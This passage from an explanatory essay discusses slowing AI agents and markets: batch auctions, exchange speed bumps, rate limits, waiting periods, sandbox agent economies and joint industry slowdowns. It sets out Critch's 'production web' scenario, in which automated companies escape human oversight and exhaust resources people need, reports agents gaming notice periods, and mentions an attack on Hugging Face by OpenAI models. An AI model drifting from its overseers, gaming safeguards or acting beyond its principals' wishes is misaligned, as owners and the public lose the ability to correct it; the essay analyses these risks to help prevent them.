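Ending the race does not give people time to respond, however. During the steep fall of 6 May 2010, an exchange with an auction every tenth of a second would have held nearly 2,700 auctions before the pause. Budish and colleagues argue in a letter to the CFTC that batching would make very brief crashes less likely, because firms that no longer fear losing these races would offer to buy or sell more shares. That is plausible, but batching would help by making the market sturdier, and people would still be unable to step in.

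The auctions would have to be far enough apart for people to respond between them. It took 42 minutes for three-quarters of the four hundred investors to stop their agents, so they would need auctions about an hour apart. Investors would then have to wait up to an hour to sell, at a price they could not know in advance. Even auctions that far apart would not prevent every harmful outcome, since the agents in Ouyang and Sui's experiment traded in separate rounds and still produced bubbles.

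### What happened when exchanges added delays

Some exchanges have added a delay, known as a *speed bump*, without switching to auctions. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX uses that time to update certain orders that are set to follow the market price, before a faster firm can trade against them at the old price. The delay is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change who arrives first.

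In 2015, the Canadian exchange Alpha added a delay, or speed bump, of one to three milliseconds to orders that trade immediately. It let firms change offers they had already posted there without waiting, so they could withdraw an offer when they saw prices move elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether this raised costs for people trading on other Canadian exchanges. The SEC rejected a similar plan from the US exchange operator Cboe in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues list five proposals for speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, and find no broad consensus about what regulators should do.

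Slower trading has not spread far. IEX handles only a few per cent of US share trading. Another exchange, NYSE American, copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders in batches every few seconds, but switched to continuous trading in 2020. A single exchange cannot easily slow the whole market, because traders can go elsewhere. According to Aquilina and colleagues, US shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues.

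These delays are also far too short for people to react. A chess grandmaster takes about 1,900 times as long as IEX's delay just to notice that her king is in checkmate.

### The production web

Trading firms still have people who set their strategies and can switch their systems off. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines competition going further, until companies run without any human input. He presents this as a story about how people could die out without any single person or AI being the cause.

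The story begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Companies that let the software make nearly all their decisions act faster and win business, so their competitors have to do the same. The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and electricity, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

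Critch tells the story in several ways to show that the ending doesn't depend on who does what. In one version, regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more business, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind. In the fastest version, a "flash economy", automated organisations have deals with almost every major company within 150 days. They start building well-defended factories within six months, before people can organise opposition. Governments are slow to act partly because the organisations are giving away houses and food.

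He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Likewise, shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would leave the competition in place. He therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve individual systems.

In the story, competition worsens both sides of the timescale condition for people. Faster deals shorten the time they have to respond. Missing records and their growing dependence on the companies lengthen the time they need, until no response is possible. But the story isn't evidence that this will happen, and Critch takes no position on how quickly it could.

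#### Would an obedient company still serve its owners?

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, objected in the comments that the story depends on AI systems that fail to serve their owners. He accepted that competition would make companies automate and invest as efficiently as they could, but he argued that it doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. An AI-run company that really served its shareholders would still hold its wealth for them. If food or oxygen ran short, it would try to secure some. Its automated chief executive would have good reason to tell the board where events were heading.

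Christiano thought that looking after people would cost such a company little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on herself. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, her share falls by only about a third.

Critch replied that the automated chief executive would at first consult its board regularly. Because these meetings slow the company down, the board tells the chief executive to decide more things alone, while wishing other boards would stop doing the same. The chief executive obeys, and the company drifts away from what the board wants. Christiano answered that a system that drifts like this whenever nobody is checking it is clearly misaligned.

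Their disagreement is largely about how often people need to check. If an AI can serve its owners faithfully for years without supervision, their slowness hardly matters, and Christiano's objection succeeds. If it needs correcting every week, a company that corrects it only once a month has an advantage, and each board faces the choice in the payoff table. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth for AI systems capable of running a large company.

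The objection is strongest against the slow version of the story, where an AI that sees the danger has years to explain it. It is weaker when the danger lies only in the agents' combined effect, as it did with the four hundred trading agents, because each company's AI may find nothing wrong in its own accounts. It also barely covers people who own no shares. Another participant in the discussion argued that faithful AI advisers would warn governments, and that a handful of powerful countries could then force a slowdown. That would work only if the warning came early enough for those countries to agree on what to do.

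### Keeping agents' markets apart from everyone else's

If people cannot slow the agents down, they might still slow the spread of the agents' effects. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes partly separating the markets where AI agents trade with each other from the rest of the economy. It calls such a set of markets a "sandbox economy". The sandbox's *permeability* is the extent to which events inside it affect the outside world, and the reverse. Agents could use their own currency, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money.

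Suppose that companies' agents buy and sell computing time in credits, which the companies can exchange for pounds only once a day, after an official has checked the total. If the price of computing time collapses at ten in the morning, the agents may make thousands more trades by lunchtime, but no pounds change hands until the next day. People can choose how long to delay the exchange without slowing the agents' trading.

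Losses would still cross the border, however. If a company's million credits become worthless, the company is immediately poorer, and its bank may refuse it a loan that afternoon. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some leakage is unavoidable, because a fully sealed market would be useless. Technical barriers can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face.

Separation has the same problem as slowing down, because any one company gains by letting its agent pay in pounds and so make deals that others can't. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single actor controls how permeable the boundary is, so changing it requires collective action. Without it, they expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident. They also expect agents to negotiate more and more often because their owners will want the best deals, and compare this to high-frequency trading.

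### Rate limits, waiting periods and commitments in stages

People could also slow particular actions with a *rate limit*, which sets a minimum time between an agent's actions. If the coffee wholesaler let the cafés' agents respond to its stock figure only once an hour, their purchases would take nearly ten hours, instead of 19 seconds, to grow from 4 to 200 a round. The owners would then have time to respond even if they took five and a half hours, as OpenAI's staff did. But a rate limit doesn't help when many agents each act once in the same round, as when a false report makes ten thousand agents place an order.

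A *waiting period* works better than a rate limit against simultaneous action because it adds a fixed amount of time instead of multiplying the time available. Suppose agents had to give a bank 24 hours' notice before withdrawing savings, and their owners could cancel the notice. Even if all the agents gave notice in the same second, the bank and its customers would have a day before any money left.

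If giving notice is free, agents may learn to get around the wait by giving notice every day and cancelling it whenever the money isn't needed. The bank would then receive notices constantly and learn nothing from them. A small charge for each cancelled notice would discourage this, but it would also discourage people from cancelling in a real run, when the bank most wants them to.

Agents could also make commitments in stages. Suppose each café's agent can place only half of an extra order at once, and the owner has to confirm the other half the next day. Without this limit, each round of purchases was 1.5 times as large as the one before. If half as much coffee leaves the shelves, each round is only 0.75 times as large as the last, and the buying dies out after about 16 agents have ordered. A fairly small restriction can therefore stop the effect if it makes each round smaller than the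 last. The same restriction would fail if each round had been three times as large as the one before, because half of that is still 1.5.

These measures work only if whoever runs the market, or enough of the principals, cooperate. If only one bank required 24 hours' notice for withdrawals, it might lose customers to banks that paid out immediately, even if every customer would be safer with notice periods at all banks.

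### When competitors ask to slow down together

AI companies face a similar choice over how fast to develop more capable models. In 2026, some of them and some of their staff called for the industry to pace its development. A company can sincerely make this call while continuing at full speed. Firm A in the payoff table, for example, would rather the firms all go slow than all go fast, but it would lose most by slowing down alone.

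A company can also stop alone when the danger comes from its own models. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. A pause meant to give everyone else more time would benefit the company less and might harm it just as much.

A joint slowdown would require the companies to agree on what to limit, such as computing power or the release of new models, and to let someone check that they complied. They may also need a government's permission, because competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product.

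Slowing AI development would give people more time to prepare for an event, but not to respond once it had begun. If new models arrived half as often, regulators would have longer to test how agents behave together and to put trading halts or waiting periods in place. But agents already in use would still react to a false headline within minutes.

### What slowing costs

A traveller whose flight is cancelled wants her agent to rebook her before the remaining seats are gone. If every agent has to wait an hour, nobody gains an advantage, but everyone spends another hour at the airport. People could reduce this delay by letting agents take reversible actions immediately, such as holding a seat without paying for it, and making them wait only before actions they can't undo.

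The cost of slowing down depends on how much speed people give up. Aquilina and colleagues point out that trading costs clearly fell when computers replaced people on trading floors. Most of the fall came in the 1990s and early 2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Investors might therefore lose very little by giving up the last few milliseconds, but a great deal by returning to the pace of human traders.

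Slowing agents down is most dangerous when someone has to defend against a fast attack. If an attacking agent makes a move every 20 seconds and a defending agent is limited to one an hour, the attacker makes 180 moves for each of the defender's. A rule could exempt actions that only stop something, such as blocking an account or cutting a connection. But that exemption would also cover trading firms that all stop buying at once, as many did on 6 May 2010.

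People outside an agreement to slow down are also a problem, because a fast firm gains more when its rivals are slow. An exchange that holds auctions can largely avoid this because its rule applies to everyone who trades there, so a faster foreign firm gains almost nothing from its speed. A country might similarly impose waiting periods on any agent that uses its banks, wherever the agent's principal lives, but it could not impose them this way on an agent that breaks into its power stations from abroad.
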